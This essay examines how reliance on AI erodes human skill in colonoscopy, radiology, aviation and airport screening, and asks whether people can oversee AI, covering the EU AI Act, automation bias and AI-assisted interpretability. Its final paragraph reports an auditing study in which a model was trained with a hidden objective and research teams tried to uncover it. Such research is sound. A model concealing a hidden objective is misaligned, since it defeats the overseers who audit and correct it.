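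Appiah applies the argument to colonoscopy, where patients need growths to be found, whether by a person or a machine. He cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection by roughly 20%. He concludes that endoscopists would be irresponsible to refuse the help out of pride, even if using it made them slightly less skilled.

### Who notices when the machine is wrong?

Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London who wrote an editorial accompanying the Polish study, thinks AI differs from earlier technology because people have to supervise it for as long as they use it. Developers train a program at a particular time, and its results may get worse as the world changes. Even a change in the ceiling lights can make its output completely wrong, he told Rosenbluth. Doctors are supposed to protect patients from such errors, and Ahmad asks how he would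 spot them if he had lost the skill.

The stethoscope never raised this problem, because doctors still do the listening and can usually tell when the instrument is broken. When detection software misses a polyp, the screen looks the same as when there is no polyp. A hospital could regularly test its software on recorded colonoscopies, so that fewer endoscopists would need to be able to catch its errors. But some people would still need the skill to identify the polyps in those recordings, and in new ones as equipment and patients change.

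Even perfect software would not be available everywhere. Wachter gave the stethoscope as an example of harmless change, but he thinks skill loss could be dangerous during the current transition to AI, because a doctor who is used to AI may move to an employer that doesn't have it. He also doubts that doctors would notice their own decline, so they might not think to ask for retraining.

Chehade's story has a similar gap. By his account, 15 or 20 years passed before younger surgeons no longer needed to open the abdomen. In the meantime, some patients presumably depended on older surgeons who could still do it, and he doesn't say what happened when none was available.

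Human skill may also affect how well people perform while using the machine. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and a program working together told similar birds apart better than either did alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at, they overruled the program too often and made the results worse. An endoscopist who loses the ability to recognise polyps may therefore do worse with the software as well as without it.

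Losing a skill can matter to workers even when the product doesn't suffer. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp mills where operators had judged the pulp by touch, feeling whether it was slick or sticky. After the mills introduced computers, the operators sat in air-conditioned rooms and watched numbers. The new system was faster and safer, but Appiah writes that it drained the work of its meaning. That loss is real, but it isn't evidence that the pulp got worse.

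### How much aided work makes up for the loss?

Whether patients gain overall depends on how often doctors use the software and how much it helps. Let U be the old detection rate, U′ the unaided rate after the software arrives, A the rate with the software on, and s the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists use it. The new overall rate is

sA + (1 − s)U′

and it exceeds U when

s > (U − U′) / (A − U′)

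provided that A is greater than U. If it isn't, using the software in every colonoscopy still won't restore the old rate.

In the Polish study, U was 28.4% and U′ was 22.4%, so the top of the fraction is 6.0 points. The bottom depends on which figure one uses for A:

| Detection rate with AI (A) | Where the figure comes from | Share of colonoscopies that need AI |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | Old rate plus the 8.1-point gain from pooled trials | More than 43% |
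| 34.1% | Old rate plus 20% of itself | More than 51% |
| 25.3% | Rate observed in Poland | No share is enough |

The second row uses Appiah's figure, a gain of 20%. This is about the same size as the loss, because the fall of six percentage points is 21% of 28.4%. The gain looks much larger in Appiah's comparison because he gives the loss in percentage points. Endoscopists would have to use the software about half the time for the gain to offset the loss.

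The Polish endoscopists used AI in 53% of the later colonoscopies analysed, and found adenomas in 24.0% of all these patients. If they had found them in 36.5% of the patients they examined with AI, the overall rate would have been 29.9%, slightly higher than before.

These figures are only illustrative. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both A and U′ are too low to compare with the old rate. If unaided skill didn't fall at all, as the Norwegian trial suggests, any use of software that raises detection is a gain. The answer depends mainly on A, which is a reason to measure it in each clinic instead of assuming that trial results will apply there.

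The calculation also treats U′ as fixed, although endoscopists who use AI more might get worse without it. With A at 36.5%, this decline would hardly affect the average. Once endoscopists used the software in 78% of colonoscopies, the overall rate would match the old one even if they found nothing in the rest. Colonoscopy would then be useless for patients at any clinic without the software.

### When reliance and skill loss reinforce each other

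The share of aided work may itself depend on skill, because people who become worse at working alone have more reason to use AI. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, worked out when this becomes a self-reinforcing loop. In their model, each person in a large population does a task either alone or with AI. Skill rises towards a maximum of 1 while a person works alone and falls towards a floor, η, while they use AI. People occasionally compare their results with someone else's and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

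Working alone is worth b_h times a person's skill. Using AI is worth b_a − cx, where x is the share of people who use it. The term cx is there because AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so it loses value through lack of originality as more people produce it. In the simplest version of the model, average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x, and subtracting one value from the other gives the advantage of using AI:

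b_a − b_h + [b_h(1 − η) − c]x

The outcome depends on the bracket, whose first part is the skill that people lose by using AI and whose second part is the loss of originality. If the bracket is negative, each new user makes AI less attractive to everyone else, and use levels off. If it is positive by more than a small margin, each new user makes AI more attractive, because average skill falls. In that case, over some range of b_a, the same population with the same AI can settle into either little AI use and high skill or heavy use and low skill.

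After people switch to AI, its benefit has to fall below the level at which they switched before they go back. In one example, where b_h is 1, c is 0.25 and the floor is zero, people switch to AI in large numbers when its benefit, b_a, rises past about 0.925, but they don't switch back until it has fallen to about 0.325.

This simple version exaggerates the loop because it gives people who work alone only the average skill. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person separately, those who kept working alone stayed skilled, so working alone remained worthwhile. If people stick with one way of working for about as long as their skill takes to adjust, the two turning points move to about 0.79 and 0.96. The population is then less likely to get stuck, but more likely to divide into experts and people who depend on AI.

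The model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, that practice always restores it, that the AI never improves, and that people are free to choose and can see how others are doing. Frigerio and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and they warn against treating its results as forecasts.

Some of these assumptions suit medicine badly. A correct diagnosis doesn't lose value because other doctors agree with it, so c should be close to zero, which makes the loop stronger. But hospitals often decide when doctors use AI, which could prevent the loop. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled a single learner and found only one stable level of skill when the learner handed over a fixed share of tasks. Two outcomes were possible only when the learner relied more on AI whenever the AI did better. The Japanese endoscopy centre in effect fixed the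 share at about half, and unaided detection there didn't decline, which fits the model but doesn't confirm it.

The loop also occurs only if the floor, meaning the skill kept by people who always use AI, is low enough. In the example with c at 0.25, the bracket falls to zero if they keep three-quarters of their full skill. Whether colonoscopy has such a loop therefore depends partly on how much skill endoscopists lose, which is still in dispute after the Polish and Norwegian studies.

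Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, adds that the outcome depends partly on what people learned before they got the tool. With the values he chose, someone who had never learned the task became dependent once the tool's availability reached about 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained person became dependent at about 87%. The outcome also depends on how much of the tool's working its user can reconstruct. A map lets people learn how places relate to one another, but satellite navigation mostly gives them instructions. A box around a polyp falls somewhere in between, since it shows where to look but not why. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. He suggests making a tool more available and then less available to the same people to see whether their skill returns.

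Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and identify a tipping point, when AI reaches about 85% of the best possible performance. The support for this figure is much weaker than it looks. They set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single result, which, as they acknowledge, leaves no data to test the model. They also attributed the whole fall found in Poland to AI, and treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill.

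AI need not make people's thinking worse. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, modelled general reasoning and accumulated knowledge instead of a particular skill. In one set of scenarios, AI weakens reasoning but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. Both decline if the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, and both improve if it is more than about 1.9 times as large. Between those thresholds, knowledge grows but reasoning declines. They chose the sizes of these effects rather than measuring them, and their model has no variable for how much people rely on AI, so it can't show whether relying on AI leads people to rely on it more.

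### When a skill can safely lapse

Astronomers could safely stop timing stars by ear because the transit micrometer gave better results and observatories could check timings against an artificial star. A skill is much harder to give up safely when the only way to check the machine is for a person to do the same work.

Losing a skill also matters more when the work can't wait for broken software to be fixed, as when a pilot has to land a plane. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy. For the loss not to matter, the machine also has to be available wherever people will need it, including at their next employer, and it has to improve results for the patients it serves worst as well as on average.

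When failures are rare but serious, a few people can keep the skill for everyone. The US Naval Academy brought back basic navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy might jam satellite signals. Appiah argues that such reserve skills need only exist somewhere in the system, since a few proficient sailors may be enough to steady a fleet. This works only if those people can reach the problem in time. There must also be enough of them to teach others, because relearning is much slower once the last experts have retired.

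By these tests, surgeons can let their open-surgery skills lapse only for complications they can reliably treat with keyhole surgery, and only if a colleague who can still do open surgery is nearby to treat the rest. Endoscopists still need to be able to find polyps themselves, because many of them work without software, and those who have it are supposed to notice when it fails.

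## What keeps unaided skill alive?

Nobody has yet shown how to stop doctors from losing skill to AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, said in a June 2026 article reprinted by Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Some evidence supports several measures, but much of it comes from outside medicine or concerns only the decisions people make while the machine is on.

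### Flying by hand on purpose

If skills fade through disuse, the obvious remedy is practice. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary passenger flights, and at least occasionally to fly the whole departure and arrival that way. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights, under conditions that each airline should set out in its manual. Neither document is binding. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain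 altitude.

Pilots also need to practise the right things. The 747 pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were than holding an altitude, so switching off only the autopilot would not have exercised their weakest skills. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's real ability. It suggests less predictable ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

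It is less clear how often pilots should practise. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they rest on validated scientific evidence. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to calculate an interval by assuming that unused skill fades exponentially:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill when practice stops, t is the time since then, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets the minimum acceptable skill at 80% of the starting level and estimates λ from a 30% decline in cognitive skills over four months. Pilots would then reach the minimum after about two and a half months. But Leonidov attributes the 30% figure to the 747 experiment by Casner and colleagues, which did not measure any pilot's decline over time. The formula may be reasonable, but the estimate of two and a half months is not based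 on a sound measurement.

Many airlines don't follow the regulators' advice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of 23 airlines presented by Sunjoo Advani, an aviation-training consultant. The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots, so their reasons are mostly managers' accounts of why pilots don't practise. They said pilots fear being caught outside the set limits by flight data monitoring, which airlines use to check recorded flights for deviations. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights. Less experienced pilots also practise less than experienced ones, although they presumably need it more.

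Pilots' fear of monitoring is a problem because EASA recommends using that monitoring to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise. Airlines need that information, but pilots who expect to get into trouble for small deviations will leave the autopilot on. Using the recordings of hand-flown approaches only for training might help.

In medicine, the equivalent would be regular days or cases without AI. The evidence on whether this protects skill is mixed. The Japanese and Polish endoscopists both did about half their colonoscopies without AI, but unaided detection fell only among the Polish ones. If the software helps, patients examined without it also miss out on that benefit.

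Radiologists could avoid that problem by practising on old images with known diagnoses. Advani considers flight simulators too forgiving to replace real flying, but an archived X-ray is the same image a radiologist once read at work. Radiologists could also check their answers immediately, which they can seldom do in ordinary work. The main drawback is the time this practice would take.

### Committing to an answer first

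Hospitals can build some practice into ordinary work by having doctors record their own reading before they see the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Recording an answer first therefore seems to protect radiologists from bad advice partly by making them less open to advice in general. It did not make the work take longer, which surprised the researchers.

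Reading an image before seeing the machine's marks has an uncertain effect on lasting skill. Someone who reads first has to practice searching the whole image, which a reader may skip if the marks are already there. But readers who know that help is coming may search less of the image, as the non-experts did in the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people who made nutrition decisions before seeing an AI's recommendation and explanation improved their decisions but showed no learning. In another experiment, participants did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and they had to draw the conclusion themselves. These people were acquiring knowledge rather than maintaining an old skill, so experienced radiologists might still benefit from reading scans before seeing the AI's output.

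### Keeping the two judgements apart

A hospital can also have a person and a machine read each scan separately, then combine the results. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested this in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women, and radiologists then discussed the suspicious ones. Readings by one radiologist and the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for readings by the two radiologists.

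Signal detection theory shows why a second, separate judgement is valuable. If the person and the machine make unrelated errors, the best way of combining their evidence gives

d′ (both) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (machine)²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 would together reach 2.5. If the person's d′ fell to 1.0, their combined d′ would fall to about 2.2. In practice, the gain from combining them is smaller because people and machines tend to miss some of the same faint tumours. It also shrinks if the person sees the machine's answer first and starts copying its errors.

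This arrangement saves one of the two human readings, but the remaining radiologist still has to search every image, which limits the savings and keeps the radiologist in practice. The arrangement also leaves a record of what the radiologist found alone, which a hospital could use to check for a decline in skill over the years. However, Dembrower and colleagues tested cancer detection and did not test whether radiologists kept their skill.

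### Weapons that aren't there

Airport screeners may go a whole career without seeing a real bomb. To give them something to find, threat image projection inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After checking the bag, the screener sees a message that they caught a test image or missed one.

The planted weapons give screeners feedback and make targets less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested both in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed. But after brief bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, people kept a suitable criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. In these experiments, rarity had changed people's criterion, not their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell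 targets from other items. The results are therefore good evidence that planted weapons keep screeners ready to report a weapon, but weaker evidence that they preserve the ability to recognise one.

Airports can also use the results to measure detection. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling plenty of results before judging anyone, because some weapons are much harder to see than others, depending on their angle and what else is in the bag. They also recommended a large and representative library of weapons, because screeners might simply learn the pictures in a small one, as the novices in the lung-tumour experiment learned their training images. The European Union's 2015 aviation security rules accept this kind of on-the-job training only if the library has at least 6,000 images.

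Hospitals could plant test cases too, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. A hospital that did this permanently would have to keep planted cancers out of real patients' records, and every planted case would take time away from a real one. If the detection software marked the planted cancers, the hospital would be measuring the radiologist and the software together. To measure unaided performance, it would have to hide the marks for a whole reading session, because a radiologist who is used to them might assume that an unmarked image is clear.

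### Making acceptance less automatic

A program can also make its answer slightly harder to accept. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing. In the experiment, 199 people chose how to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The designs required them to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click a button to request it.

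In the experiment, people accepted wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing designs than when they saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation or its stated certainty. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, which could make such designs hard to keep in a busy clinic. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The experiment measured decisions made with the AI's help, so it supports using cognitive forcing to protect against automation bias, but not against deskilling.

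In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did test people after taking the AI away. In August 2026, they randomly assigned 704 adults in the UK to practise ten fraction problems either without AI or with one of four versions of a chatbot. The participants then solved six new problems alone. The chatbot gave guidance freely, but gave a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it.

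In two of the four versions, people received metacognitive feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problems. The researchers also tested a reward of points with no cash value. In two versions, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

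| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the complete answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The reward reduced chatbot use but had no measurable effect on either outcome.

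The evidence for the feedback is promising but thin. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of both effects and used one-sided tests, which need less evidence to reach significance. With an ordinary two-sided test, the improvement on the final problems would have narrowly missed significance. People also took the test immediately after practising, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts.

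The feedback also had little harm to prevent. People with the plain chatbot did only slightly worse than those without AI, and the difference could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that the harm was small because people had to ask for complete answers. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain chatbot ever did so, whereas 61% of people in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had used theirs mainly to get answers. If that explanation is right, having to ask may protect learning with very little inconvenience.

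Feedback could show radiologists how often they changed a reading to match the software, and how often the change was right. That might make them think harder the next time they disagree with it. But a radiologist whose screen already shows the software's marks can't choose to search without them, whereas people doing fractions can decide how much help to request.

### Checking with the software off

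A hospital won't know whether its measures are preserving skill unless it tests people unaided. Endoscopy clinics could note whether the software was on for each colonoscopy and track the detection rate when it was off. But an endoscopist whose true rate is 28% would typically score anywhere from 19% to 37% over 100 colonoscopies, so a fall as large as the Polish one could easily go unnoticed in one person's results. A department could detect a smaller change by pooling its endoscopists' results, though this might hide one person's decline.

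Results are easier to compare when everyone reads the same images. Britain's breast-screening programme has long used a standard test called PERFORMS, in which readers assess sets of 60 challenging mammograms and can check their results against the correct answers. If readers keep taking it without AI, it could reveal a loss of skill across the whole programme. But a good score would not prove that they search as carefully at work, because the radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues did better in the laboratory than in the clinic.

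Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported in October that American hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, describes a review at the hospital system Banner Health that every AI tool has to pass before trainees use it. The system's head of academic work warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. The review may keep unsuitable tools away from trainees, but only a later test can show whether they have learned to work without the approved ones.

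No medical professional body appears to have made regular testing with the AI off a general requirement. Hospitals are still deciding what such a test should cover. In November, Tanner quoted Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asking "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Aviation is further ahead because airline pilots must pass regular proficiency checks. But Leonidov points out that the manual flying in these checks is usually brief and forms part of a larger exercise, so a pilot can pass without having flown by hand for long at any time that year.

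## Can people oversee AI whose observations they cannot make themselves?

Testing people with the machine off makes sense only for work they can do without it. A radiologist can read an X-ray alone, but nobody can look at the billions of numbers inside a language model and see what they represent. Companies and regulators still expect people to oversee both language models and AI that reads X-rays.

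### Why supervising can be harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why overseeing an automated system is difficult. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator must then do whatever the designers couldn't automate, watch the system, and take over if it fails.

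Operators need practice to take over from automation. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output smoothly and in few steps, while a novice overshoots in both directions. This skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when the automation fails, and may not be able to tell whether the plant's odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Yet a failure usually creates unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

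Watching for a failure is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect the failure, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argues that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" even for an operator who has lost no skill. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it may not be good enough to tell which ones to accept.

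That argument would apply even if the Norwegian endoscopy trial is right and experienced doctors keep their skill. But "impossible" is too strong. Someone who makes more mistakes than the machine can still catch some of the machine's mistakes, provided the two don't make the same ones.

### How much does a human check add?

Suppose a machine misses 10% of tumours, and a radiologist reading alone also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of tumours escape both. Now suppose the radiologist simply accepts the machine's reading for 80% of the tumours it misses, and searches properly for the rest. The share that escapes both is

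10% × (80% + 20% × 10%) = 8.2%

The radiologist now catches fewer than two in ten of the machine's misses, instead of nine in ten. The 80% figure is plausible. When Dratsch and colleagues gave inexperienced radiologists wrong advice, the radiologists chose the wrong grade for 80% of the mammograms, though they would have misgraded some of those anyway.

The same calculation shows how much the radiologist's own skill matters:

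| Share of the machine's misses that the radiologist accepts without searching | Tumours missed by both if the radiologist alone misses 10% | Tumours missed by both if the radiologist alone misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

Losing skill triples the number of tumours a radiologist misses if they always search for tumours themselves, but hardly changes it if they usually accept the machine's reading. A hospital therefore gains little from preserving its radiologists' skill unless they use it. Losing skill may also make radiologists defer more, since people who doubt their own skill have more reason to accept the machine's reading.

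Even a radiologist who never defers to the machine may add less than the table suggests, because people and machines tend to miss the same faint tumours. If the radiologist misses half of the tumours the machine missed, together they miss 5% of all tumours.

Experiments outside radiology also give reasons for doubt. Margondai and colleagues describe an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used older and simpler AI systems, and their results varied widely. In a later experiment on diagnosis, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored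 92%.

These results support Bainbridge's worry about asking people to check a system that is better than they are. They also show that the problem can be too little trust, because the doctors would have scored higher by following GPT-4 more often.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it safely. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

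According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such a system have duties too, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not specify whether "competence" includes being able to do the task without the system. A radiologist may understand automation bias and have full authority to overrule the software, but still fail to see the tumour it missed. The duty concerning automation bias is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can check whether the instructions include a warning more easily than whether a tired radiologist heeds it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the circumstances of its use cause the bias.

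The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. This rule could catch many errors if the two people judge independently, but far fewer if both defer to the machine.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have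 to support them in learning about it.

### Does the law assume abilities that people lack?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, including an early draft of the AI Act. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may use their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

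People who oversee algorithms both accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Police in London judged that matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and Green cites evidence that this leads to too many detentions and to harsher treatment of Black defendants. Neither better explanations nor training has solved the problem. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

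Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems seem safe and shifting the blame for their errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Green holds the chief and the technology companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system known to be unreliable.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and has real power to intervene may protect people better than someone who routinely approves its decisions. That is plausible, but Bainbridge thought people couldn't do a good job of monitoring a system that seldom fails.

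The Act imposes other safety requirements, but under Article 14, oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after those requirements are met. This leaves overseers with the errors developers couldn't prevent, much as Bainbridge's operators got the tasks designers couldn't automate.

A better reply is that human checks sometimes work. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. In Stockholm, one radiologist and an AI, each reading the mammograms separately, found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. Green's verdict is therefore too sweeping if it applies to every kind of oversight. But these results also support Green's remedy, that agencies should have to show that a particular form of oversight works and get public approval before they use the algorithm.

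Article 14 doesn't set a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement without one. Margondai and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the system's output and counting how many the overseers detect. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport screening largely avoids this problem by telling screeners immediately when a weapon was only a test image.

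### When a model makes the observation

A skilled person can at least look at the same medical images and faces as the machine. But AI researchers increasingly depend on models for observations that people cannot make or don't have time to make.

The field has given little attention to how this affects human skill. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. The evidence is indeed early, since the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results and most of the experiments on reasoning lasted less than an hour. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found that developers gave much less attention to deskilling than to risks such as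 cyberattacks. One explanation they offer is that harm to people's thinking is harder to identify early than, for example, violent content.

To understand how a language model works, researchers have to interpret its neurons, the small units that respond more or less strongly to each piece of text. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, then wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. It then predicted the neuron's responses to other text from that description alone. The researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real responses. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

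GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, but the researchers compared the predictions with real measurements, so the scores didn't depend only on GPT-4's assessment of its own work. A good score can still mislead. Huang and colleagues tested descriptions from the same project and found that even the ones GPT-4 seemed most confident in had high error rates. Changing the neurons also had little or none of the effect on the studied model's behaviour that the descriptions implied.

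A person can check such a description without reading neurons. They can look at passages where the neuron responded strongly, and write new ones where it should respond if the description is right. They can also change the activity and see how the model's behavior changes. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. Anyone could see that the pattern had something to do with the bridge. But the researchers had extracted millions of such patterns, far too many for people to test individually.

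Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much of its AI research and development they do. In September 2026 it reported that, by the models' ratings, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

No instrument can determine what counts as "leading" a piece of work, so a person has to check the model's ratings by reading records of the work and judging who made the important decisions. The staff who did the work could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. If they disagreed with the model, it wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because people may overstate their own contribution.

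The increase may be more reliable than the 26% itself. Astronomers who timed every star equally late still got the intervals right, and a model that always gives Claude slightly too much credit could still measure growth fairly well, but only if its bias stays the same. The bias could change if Claude started doing different kinds of work or if Anthropic used a different model to rate it.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the rules. A person can run the check without understanding the proof or trusting the model that wrote it.

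The program can't check whether the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. A small difference in a definition can make a hard theorem easy. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement about fractions may hold in Lean where mathematicians would normally call it meaningless. Someone who knows the field has to read the statement and its definitions, and decide whether the result matters. But they may not need to read the proof, which is often much longer. The manuscripts without Lean proofs still need ordinary expert review, and OpenAI says they could contain errors.

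Green's claim that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one may be true of predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime, but it isn't true of a Lean proof, which is far easier to check than to find. A nodule that an AI has marked is also easier to check than to find, but a mammogram it has called clear is no easier to check than to read unaided.

### The case for first-hand skill

The best reason for overseers to have the skill themselves is that they may notice something nobody thought to test for. Antonia Maury found a new way to classify stars because she looked at more than her instructions required. Bainbridge points out that written procedures can't cover every failure, so it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers treat variation in how people work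 as a problem, even though their usual solutions depend on it.

But this can't be a general requirement, because nobody has ever seen an X-ray or read a neuron unaided. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of overseer: domain experts, who can judge whether an output is correct, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect when AI fails. Neurons have no domain experts of the usual kind, so researchers have to develop their skill by experimenting on models.

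### Trusting a machine as one trusts a microscope

Scientists have long trusted instruments that show them things they can't otherwise see. The philosopher Ian Hacking explained why in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Small dense bodies in blood platelets appeared under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work in completely different ways. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same illusion in the same places.

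To compare the images, scientists placed the platelets on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares. The makers had drawn the grid large and then shrunk it photographically, so everyone knew what a good microscope should show, even though the letters were too small to see with the naked eye. Hacking also thought people learn to see through a microscope partly by doing things to the specimen, such as injecting a cell with fluid and watching the result.

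AI researchers can use all of these methods. Strengthening the bridge pattern in Claude resembles injecting the cell. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like making the grid in 2025, when they trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment shows that the methods can work, although an objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

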